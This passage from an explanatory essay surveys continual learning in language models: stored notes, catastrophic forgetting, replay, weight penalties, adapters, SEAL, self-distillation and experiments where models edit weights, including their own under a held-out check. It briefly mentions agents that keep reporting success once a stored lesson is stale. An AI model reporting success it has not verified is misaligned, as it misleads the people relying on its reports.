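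In tests with complete documentation, telling the agents about the update through a notice and version number raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check what the service had saved raised it to 91%, but required more than twice as many calls to the model as a task where their stored experience was still valid. These were small, artificial services, each with a single hidden change. Still, a lesson that stops an agent from checking its work is an obstacle to near-flawless accuracy, because the agent will keep reporting success after the lesson is out of date.

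Condensing notes causes a different kind of loss. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software often replaces it with a summary. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, found that this removed 60% of the facts and 54% of the project's constraints on average. Before the summary, the models could find every fact they were asked for, even with the window 97.5% full. Afterwards they fell back on ordinary default choices, and no error message warned that anything was missing. An assistant that had agreed never to email customers on a Sunday might start doing so. Zahn and Chana recommend their own alternative, which stores each fact as a separate record. ACE's separate entries offer similar protection unless someone asks the model to summarise the whole list.

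### Whether notes could replace changes to the weights

The dispute over lasting learning is partly about how far these methods can go. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel rejects relying on long contexts, but first he explains the case for it. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become useful. A model that could keep those six months in its context window might learn the job without any change to its weights. Models already learn well within a session, and developers keep finding ways to extend the window.

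Current context windows are much too small to hold a full record of six months' work. Six months is about 125 working days, so a window of two million tokens would leave 16,000 tokens for each day, a quarter of what Apple's researchers allowed a model for one attempt at a puzzle. For now, a model that learns a job through its context has to rely on condensed notes or searches of a larger store, with the failures described above.

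Patel argues that lessons must eventually go into the weights. The temporary cache that holds a model's context grows with everything the model learns, and he thinks this can't continue across more and more users. He also argues that people compress their experience instead of keeping a complete record of it, which helps them see general patterns. Finally, he considers it wasteful that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users but does almost nothing to improve the model, even though everyday use reveals the mistakes it makes in real organisations.

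He also doubts that enough practice before release could make later learning unnecessary. A developer can run a thousand copies of a programming exercise, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company to find out which decision mattered. A model would have to learn how to run a campaign or start a company from a small amount of real-world experience.

Dario Amodei is more optimistic, but he did not describe his evidence in the August 2025 remark that Transformer quotes. In a later conversation with Patel, he said a model may perform worse on long contexts if its developers trained it on short ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned in short tasks don't transfer well to long ones. But it also suggests that developers could remedy the problem by training models at the lengths they will have to handle.

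The experiments with notes answer some of Patel's objections. A searchable store can grow without filling the context window. Notes are a form of compression too, and GEPA's prompts and ACE's playbooks helped with new tasks. A company can also keep the lessons when it replaces its model, since Mistral and Sonnet could use each other's notes.

His case is stronger for skills that are hard to put into words, such as playing the violin, which nobody learns just by reading a great violinist's notes. But models also failed at banking tasks, where the answer could be written down exactly. Mistral received the correct actions after every failure and still never solved 65 of the 97 tasks. The results don't show whether it missed the relevant stored note or couldn't carry out the instructions. Sonnet, with the same kind of corrections, left only 35 unsolved. So part of the limit is how well a model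 writes and uses notes, and better models could improve on that even if their weights stay fixed after release.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei and predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer, which does not give his reasons. The year isn't over, and the prediction leaves "satisfying" undefined. A good set of notes might satisfy a company if its agent stops repeating mistakes, but it would not satisfy Patel, because the lessons would still be outside the weights.

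## Why new training can erase old knowledge

Patel wants a model's lessons to end up in its weights. A developer can add a lesson to the weights by training the model on it, but each weight contributes to many answers, so an update that corrects one answer can make others worse. Researchers call a sudden, severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

### A correction with two weights

Training changes the weights by a rule called gradient descent:

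$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the penalty *L* rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step.

For example, a model with only two weights, *w* = (1, 0), could make a prediction by multiplying each input number by its weight and adding the results. For an old case, (1, 0.5), it correctly predicts the target, 1. For a new case, (0.5, 1), it predicts 0.5, but the target is 0.

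If the penalty is half the squared error, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, or 0.5 × (0.5, 1). With a learning rate of 0.8, a single step corrects the new case:

$$(1,\,0) - 0.8 \times 0.5 \times (0.5,\,1) = (0.8,\,-0.4)$$

The prediction for the new case is now 0, as it should be. But the prediction for the old case has fallen from 1 to 0.6, although nothing in the new case contradicted it.

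The size of the damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. The overlap here is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, found by multiplying the inputs number by number and adding the results. If this sum had been 0, the old prediction would not have changed. Overlap also makes a correction useful for more than one question, but the update rule does not separate wanted changes from unwanted ones.

A different step would have gotten both cases right. Moving the weights in the direction (1, −2) never changes the old prediction, because that direction is orthogonal to the old input: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. Adding one third of (1, −2) takes the weights to (1.333, −0.667), where the old prediction is still 1 and the new one is 0.

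This gets harder as the number of facts grows. The two cases already determine both weights, so the model could learn a third fact only if it was consistent with them. A language model has billions of weights, but a safe step must preserve everything the model should remember. The training program computes each step from the new examples alone, so it can't identify which directions are safe. In a network with many layers, the effect of one weight also depends on the others, so a direction that is safe at first may become unsafe as training changes the weights.

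### The network that forgot how to add

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to this problem in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which they taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 7 + 1, until it knew them all. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After 10 rounds it was 1%, and after 15 it was zero.

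People forget too, but more slowly. In an earlier study by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually.

French attributed the networks' forgetting largely to overlap. Many units in a network respond to each input, so different inputs share units and weights. Researchers reduced forgetting by making only a few units respond at a time, but the networks then generalised less well, because sharing lets a network apply old knowledge to new cases.

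The order of training matters as well. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, took as long to relearn the 40-second wait as if they had never known it, but rats that learned both waits in the same period could switch between them quickly. Earlier training can also reduce forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared when a network had first trained on random samples from a subject with a regular structure. This is encouraging for language models, which train on a vast range of text before anyone tries to teach them something new.

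### Replay

If a program trains the two-weight model on both cases in turn, the weights settle at (1.333, −0.667), and nobody has to work out the safe direction in advance. Replay applies this idea by mixing old examples into the new training.

The most thorough way to preserve old knowledge is to train a new network on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with a substantial amount of new data most often do this and discard the old network. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. Replaying a sample of the old data during new training is cheaper, but it still requires the old examples, and the original training data of a released model is often secret.

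Language models can avoid forgetting old tasks by generating their own practice examples. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small transformer on four tasks in succession, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, the model lost its ability to do earlier tasks as it learned each new one. When the team first had the model generate examples of its earlier tasks and mixed them into the training data for the next task, it forgot nothing.

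They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its original training data, such as the start of a medical article or a retelling of Cinderella. The training then penalised any change in the probabilities the model assigned to the next token in this text. This almost eliminated the losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. But when the team replayed another model's training data and simply trained Llama to predict it, Llama forgot more than it did without replay.

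Replay requires extra computation, and it can't create room in a full network. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. They trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, then tried to improve its Spanish without harming its English. They couldn't do both, although they could with a similar model that had much less training. Companies often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run, and the long training may make them harder to teach later.

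Replaying a model's own text can also make mistakes harder to correct, because it preserves the model's old predictions whether or not they are true. If some of the generated text names Sydney as the capital of Australia, replaying it works against teaching the model that the capital is Canberra.

### Protecting the important weights

A penalty on changing the weights avoids the need for old examples during later training. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When a network that has learned task A moves on to task B, the method minimises

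$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for errors on task B. In the second, *w*<sub>i</sub> is the current value of weight *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is its value after task A, and *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much task A depends on it. The constant *λ* sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The second term pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to task A.

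In the two-weight example, the importance of each weight is the square of the old input number it multiplies, so the values are 1 and 0.25. Of the weight pairs that get the new case exactly right, the one with the smallest penalty is about (0.94, −0.47). The prediction for the old case is then 0.71, which is better than 0.6 but still wrong. The formula treats each weight separately, so it does not account for how changes in two weights can cancel each other out.

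Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. The network learned many tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors, whereas a penalty that protected all weights equally kept it from learning the second task properly. The team also trained an agent on ten Atari games, where playing every game at human level or better would earn a total score of 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but the agent learned to play several games with the new method.

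Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments and again found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks. These networks were tiny compared with a language model. The method also has to store each weight's old value and importance, and *MSSR* (2026) notes that importance is hard to estimate reliably across billions of weights. It describes replay as more practical for language models.

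### Low-rank adapters

A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. In a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a large table of weights *W* becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains about 6.6 million weights. With *B* only 8 columns wide and *A* only 8 rows high, the adapter contains about 41,000, or 0.6% as many.

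Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. This makes mistakes in training easy to undo, but the model also loses what it learned through the adapter. A company could keep a separate adapter for each subject, although it would then need a way to choose the right one for each question. An adapter's small size also limits which changes it can make to the model.

An adapter can still cause forgetting while it is in use, because it changes the outputs of the layers it is attached to. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, reports that a LoRA adapter learns less than ordinary training does and also forgets less. But when Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a transformer with 205 million weights, an adapter learned less than ordinary training did and forgot more. Training few weights therefore doesn't guarantee that old answers will survive,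 since a small change can still affect many answers.

### How much language models forget in practice

Companies train their models in several further stages after pre-training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such stages in almost 30 combinations of model and training. It found mostly low to moderate forgetting, which tended to be smaller in larger models. The study counted the individual questions that a model had answered correctly before but got wrong afterwards, because an average score can hide such losses. Losses were greatest in questions about culture and general knowledge, while many answers in mathematics and logic improved.

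A model may still have some of the knowledge it appears to have lost. A model that had trained heavily on programming could answer a question about the US president and then continue with computer code, which made its answer hard to extract. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure can't always distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that has become harder to bring out. French described a similar effect in early networks, some of which seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly.

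These results show that careful, large-scale training doesn't have to wreck a model. They are weaker evidence about learning from individual mistakes, because a developer who runs one big training stage can choose the data, test the result and start over if it is bad. The developer would have far fewer chances to do this with a model that updated itself after every correction.

Some forgetting may also have a fairly simple technical cause. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of models during new training and found that the damage was concentrated in the last step, where a model scores every token in its vocabulary. The weights responsible were those for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text, probably because Adam, the usual training algorithm, takes relatively large steps for weights whose gradients have been small. Raising one constant in Adam for this part of the model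 limits those steps. Across seven stable configurations, with models of up to 12 billion weights, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the model learned. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be in place from the start.

### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can become worse at learning new material even if it has forgotten nothing, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Tests on old material can reveal forgetting, but detecting loss of plasticity requires training the network on something new and checking whether it needs more training than before or reaches a lower score.

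Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network on a long series of small image tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and they tested the network on that pair alone. The tasks stayed equally difficult on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well. It scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little or no better than a linear network, the simplest kind.

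In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five more at a time. Its training still included the earlier kinds, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds its advantage began to shrink, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the other network's. The worst failure was in a simulated robot ant, which learned to walk, then got worse and eventually failed in every attempt, even though the ground never changed.

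Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning that they hardly responded to any input. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but occasionally replaces one of its least useful units with a fresh one. It keeps a running score for each unit:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here *h* is the unit's current output and the *w*'s are the weights through which it affects the next layer. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect until training changes those outgoing weights. It also protects new units from replacement for a while. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

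Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. One of them, Hernandez-Garcia, later led a study of smaller language models at the company Zyphra, *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). The Zyphra team trained transformers on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After every full rotation, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

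Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The smallest, with 5 million weights, declined after the first rotation, and one with 83 million after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the number of 5-billion-token blocks, *T*, before the decline starts in a model with *P* weights, leaving out its token table:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{\,0.8269}$$

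Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline starts by about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 314 million weights. They roughly agree with the results of Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-weight models became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training. They saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-weight models trained on 2 trillion tokens.

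Three small models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of subject. But the decline was slow and much milder than in the image experiments. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not identify its cause. Dormant units increased in some models, but not in one that declined badly. They mention continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it.

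### Sutton and Javed's case for constant learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the paper by Dohare and colleagues, rejects the idea of learning as a stage that ends before a system is used. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience.

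They argue mainly from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, everything an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating, and no amount of pre-training can prepare a model for everything it will meet. The coding assistant's time-zone bug is a small example, since one company's software may never appear in any training data.

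Sutton and Javed make a good case that a system needs new information throughout its life, but a weaker one for putting all of it into the weights. To support the second claim, they would also need to show that stored notes are not enough, as Patel tries to do.

According to Sequoia Capital's summary of the episode, Sutton also claims that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't establish this. They measured the ability to learn new things, and the test with 100 kinds of object avoided forgetting by continuing to train on the old ones. The algorithm might make forgetting worse in some cases. It scores each unit's usefulness mostly on the last few hundred updates, so it could replace a unit needed only for a rarely used fact.

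Other remedies have better evidence from language models. Replay nearly eliminated measured forgetting in a model with a billion weights, and the change to Adam reduced it in models with up to 12 billion. In these experiments, the model usually learned one new subject, such as Verilog or Korean. None of them followed a large model through thousands of separate corrections over months of use, when small losses could add up and the model would also have to remain able to learn.

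## Methods that write new lessons into the weights

Replay, penalties and adapters limit what a model loses during new training, but a developer still has to decide what to train it on. A new lesson is often a short text, such as a page of documentation or the note about time zones from the payment bug, and training a model to predict that text may teach it almost nothing.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. They took passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and asked the model the questions without showing it the passage. It answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after training on the passage. A likely reason for the small gain is that this training rewards the model for reproducing a sentence in its original wording, whereas a question asks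 about the same fact in a different way. The passages weren't too difficult, because the model could understand them when they were in its context window.

### SEAL: training data that the model writes itself

Students often learn more from their own notes than from rereading a textbook. Zweiger and colleagues apply this idea in SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), which works in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, including restatements and conclusions that follow from it. The researchers call this list a self-edit.
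2. A training program adjusts a low-rank adapter so that the model predicts the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program compares several self-edits for the same passage, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like it.

The first two steps teach the model about the passage. The last two teach it how to write useful notes, and they are needed only during practice. In symbols, a self-edit *SE* changes the weights from *θ* to *θ′*, and the general form of the reward depends on whether the change helped:

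$$\theta' = \mathrm{Train}(\theta,\,SE), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \text{ on the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model practised for two rounds of 50 passages each, with five self-edits per passage. The table shows its accuracy on questions about new passages after it learned them either one at a time or 200 in a single training run.

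| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Much of the benefit comes from restating the passage, even without practice. With 200 passages, adding implications the model wrote before practice raised the score by 8.8 points over the passages alone, and practice added only another 2.8. With one passage, practice mattered more and brought the small model level with GPT-4.1, a much stronger writer.

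SEAL still failed to answer more than half of the questions correctly, although the model could have read the answers in the passage. For facts like these, a searchable store of notes would probably have worked better.

In a second experiment, the self-edit was a training recipe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received a few examples of an abstract puzzle from the first version of ARC and wrote a recipe that specified how to make more examples from them (for instance, by rotating or flipping the grids), how long to train on the result, and at what learning rate. It wrote five recipes for each of eight test puzzles. After practice at writing recipes, 29 of its 40 recipes (72.5%) led to a right answer, compared with 8 of 40 without practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when it did not train on their examples.

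The selection of puzzles was favourable because Zweiger and colleagues kept only those that the model could solve with the best training recipe. With a recipe designed by people, the model solved all eight. The experiment also used test-time training, which adapts the weights temporarily to the current input, so it didn't test lasting learning.

In the test more relevant to lasting learning, the model received one passage after another and kept every update. Its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as new ones arrived but didn't collapse, so the gains only partly accumulated. Zweiger and colleagues had added no protection against forgetting, and they suggest penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge.

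SEAL learned from supplied text and used its wrong answers only during practice, to judge which self-edits had worked. That practice requires questions with known answers for every passage. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so the 250 in a round would take two to three hours if run one after another. The researchers propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. This would save work, but a model that had misunderstood the passage could write questions with wrong answers and then be rewarded for learning those answers.

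*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself, which could include rewriting the software around the model. But both that study and SEAL limit self-edits to training data and training settings. The later study uses Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the main SEAL model and far less capable than the best models of the day.

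### Self-distillation: learning from oneself with an example

Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, tries to make the benefit of a correct example in the context window permanent. The model with the example acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. The "student" receives only the question and writes an answer.
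2. The "teacher" receives the question and an expert's answer to it. It then goes through the student's answer and calculates what it would have considered likely at each token.
3. A training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly as the student learns. To measure how far apart the two are at each token, the basic method uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

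$$D = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token *v*. Suppose the student answers the question about Australia's capital with "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" 20% of the time, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 1.36, and it falls to zero if the student comes to agree with the teacher. (In their experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues found that swapping *p* and *q* in the formula worked better, although their theory favours the version above.)

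Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model directly on the expert's text. That text may differ from anything the model would write, so imitating it can change many probabilities unrelated to the lesson. SDFT's target is closer to what the model would write, because the teacher is the same model with one extra piece of information. In a test on choosing the right software tool for a user's request, ordinary fine-tuning moved the model 1.26 units from its starting point, measured by the same kind of divergence, while the teacher was 0.68 units from that point.

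The student also gets guidance on its own answers, including its mistakes. This addresses a problem Kumar and colleagues found when they trained Gemini to revise its answers, which was that practice on another model's mistakes carried over poorly to fixing its own. When Shenfeld and colleagues instead trained the student on the teacher's answers, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT.

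They then trained one Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model on three skills, one after another: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began, whereas with SDFT the model improved at each new skill and kept the earlier ones. This is better evidence than SEAL's that lessons can accumulate, but it covers only three lessons, and each was a whole collection of examples. The researchers acknowledge that the model still loses some of its older abilities.

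Their experiment with new facts comes closer to correcting a model's knowledge. They used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions were directly about an event. Others depended on the new facts without referring to them, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
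|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Right article supplied in the context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions test whether a lesson also reduces related errors, and SDFT nearly eliminated those errors here. But the model started with no knowledge of the events, and learning new facts may be easier than replacing a false belief that many documents support.

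The last row is also relevant to Patel's argument that lessons must eventually go into the weights. SDFT did slightly worse than a system that always had the right article in its context. An ordinary search sometimes finds the wrong article, so SDFT might do better in practice than a system that relies on search. On this evidence, the case for putting lessons into the weights would depend on such search failures or on the extra computation that long contexts require.

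SDFT works only if the model can make good use of an example. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. SDFT was ahead by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. This trend suggests that the method could suit much larger models, but the published gains come from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

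SDFT can also preserve the way a model already reasons. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers that contained no written reasoning shortened the output of Olmo-3-7B-Think from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With SDFT, the output was still about 4,200 tokens long and accuracy rose to 43.7%. But because SDFT tends to keep a model close to its existing behaviour, it is hard to use for teaching something very different, such as reasoning at length when the model has never done so.

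The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. The student also sometimes copies phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", when the student has no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training suppresses this.

A greater limitation is that someone has to supply a good example. On the tool-use task, the model was right 42% of the time without examples and 100% of the time with them, but each example was a correct response to the same question the model had to answer. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's solutions and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher wasn't merely copying. They leave learning from imperfect examples and user conversations to future work.

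*iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution and trains the student to match it fully. If the example contains an error, the student will tend to learn the error as thoroughly as the rest. *iSDFT* therefore makes the amount of information in the teaching target adjustable, with SDFT as a special case.

SDFT takes its lesson from a supplied example but trains the model on its own output. The training changes the model most where its predictions differ from those of its better-informed version.

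### Changing some parts faster than others

SEAL and SDFT spread a lesson over weights that many abilities share. A developer can instead add a part that learns quickly and leave the rest of the network unchanged. One such part is a memory layer, a large table of slots that each hold a key and a vector. The layer compares its input with the keys and uses only the few slots that match best.

Memory layers reduce the kind of overlap that spoiled the old answer in the two-weight example, because a question about Australian cities and one about Verilog would mostly use different slots. Many topics will still share some slots, and a safe update has to avoid changing those.

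*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) selects the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines have long used to find the words most characteristic of a document. In its standard form, the score of slot *i* is

$$s_i = f_i \,\log\frac{N}{n_i}$$

where *f* is the slot's share of all lookups for the new lesson, *N* is the number of ordinary texts used for comparison, and *n* is how many of those texts also use the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the lesson's lookups but appears in 900 of 1,000 ordinary texts. Its score is about 0.005. Another accounts for only 2% but appears in just 10 ordinary texts, so its score is about 0.092. The training program would change the second slot and leave the first as it was, even though the lesson uses the first more.

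On factual questions, this balanced learning and forgetting better than training all the weights or a low-rank adapter. The paper acknowledges that searching a collection of documents is the natural solution for such questions today. Its results are only a first step toward its larger aim of a model that keeps improving at many kinds of task.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to pre-trained models. The researchers taught these models facts from two sets of trivia questions. The models learned quickly and forgot little when only selected memory slots were changed. Training all the weights taught them less and severely damaged their school maths. The paper also tests a second way to score slots, based on the same kind of divergence as SDFT. It preserved more old knowledge when the new material gave a weak signal, but the better scoring method depended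 on the task.

In both papers the lessons were supplied facts. Slots seem well suited to facts, because the program can identify which slots a sentence about Canberra activates. It is less clear where the table would hold a habit, such as checking time zones before rewriting a program, because a habit should affect the model's behaviour in situations that look quite different.

Nested Learning, a 2025 research proposal from Google, extends the division from two speeds to several. Some blocks of weights update often to take in recent information, and others update rarely to keep what should last. The design still needs a way to choose which recent lessons to make permanent, and a wrong choice would be hard to undo.

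### Astra repairs a smaller model

All these methods use gradients to calculate how the weights should change. In direct editing, a person or program instead decides which weights to change and writes new values into them. Some older techniques for correcting single facts come close to this. They calculate the vector a layer should produce when it processes, say, a city's name, then solve for the weights that would produce it. A researcher has to choose the fact and the layers.

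In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators published a blog post describing how GPT-6 Astra did this work itself. According to Hindustan Times, the model identified a network trained to play the video game Pong from the network's weights alone, set the weights of a Go-playing network directly, and fixed a known fault in a small language model.

The small model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, with about 800 million weights. It often repeated the same piece of reasoning until it reached the length limit. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* ("Like gene editing for neural networks", 2026), a Russian report on the experiment, explains that Astra could inspect the weights through Python and study the model's answers to practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

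| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on MATH-500 cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Score on IFEval (following instructions) | 21% | 62.3% |

Accuracy on MATH-500 rose sixfold, but the model probably hadn't learned any mathematics. Before the edit, it had finished only about 7% of its answers, so the repetition alone could account for nearly all its failures. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeated itself, it made no significant difference. Ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra have no single cause that an editor can find and remove.

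The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business publication Инк. That is a long time to spend on one fault in a very small model, although the repair requires no further work once made. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

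In this experiment, a frontier model edited a model thousands of times smaller. The frontier model's own weights stayed the same.

### A model that edits itself

The researchers named self-editing as a possible next step, and Fan, He and colleagues (2026), a team at several American universities, soon tried it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, they gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. The Rio Times reported the experiment's best result, and the paper shows how the model achieved it and how often it failed.

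In each session, the model could run up to 200 pieces of Python code and make 20 requests to run itself, either to answer problems or to record its internal vectors. The software blocked gradients and other training methods. To compare an edit with the original, the model answered the same problems with both sets of weights and the same random seeds. One tool it could use weakened a chosen pattern in a table of weights *W*:

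$$W' = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

The vector *u*, of length 1, represents a direction in the layer's output, and *α* is the fraction of the output along *u* to remove. With *α* = 0.05, the output shrinks by 5% along *u* and stays the same in every direction at right angles to it.

The model found that most of the answers it finished were right but that it left many unfinished. In one early session, it compared its internal vectors for 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. Editing the late layers, where the difference was greatest, made its results worse. It then weakened the difference by 5% in layer 8, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain was small and only just statistically significant.

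In later sessions, the software tested each edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The table lists the first eight of these sessions.

| Session | Outcome | Change in the check, in points | Accuracy on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | No edit kept | – | – |
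| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | +0.2 each | – |
| 8 | Submitted | +2.5 | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 were far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in session 1 could easily have been. The check was poor at identifying the best edit, since it gave sessions 1 and 8 the same result. Its margin of error was large, and it cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

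Each of the eight sessions restarted from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the last, so the three edits were separate attempts at the same problem. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the sessions and never fell. But three unrelated results have a one-in-six chance of arriving in ascending order, so the rise is not evidence that the lessons accumulated. A poor edit in a ninth session could have made the model in use worse.

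The edits also improved the answers less than it appears from the headline result. In session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, but about 86% of the finished answers were right both before and after the edit. The same is true of session 2. The model had become better at finishing its answers but not at mathematics, and a higher token limit might have recovered some of the same answers.

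The model gave eight answers to each of the 490 problems, or 3,920 in all. With the edit from session 8, 439 wrong answers became right, but 182 right answers, about 8% of those that had been right, became wrong. Some of these changes are chance, because a small change in the weights can lead the model to reason differently. Still, in a model that was already 95% accurate, a loss at that rate would outweigh any possible gain.

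Three quarters of this model's layers use linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token as ordinary attention does. The best edit, made in session 8, changed one setting in all 48 of these layers, which by the model's own account made the summary fade faster. A standard transformer has no such setting, so this edit would not carry over to one.

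### Smaller models and a damaged copy

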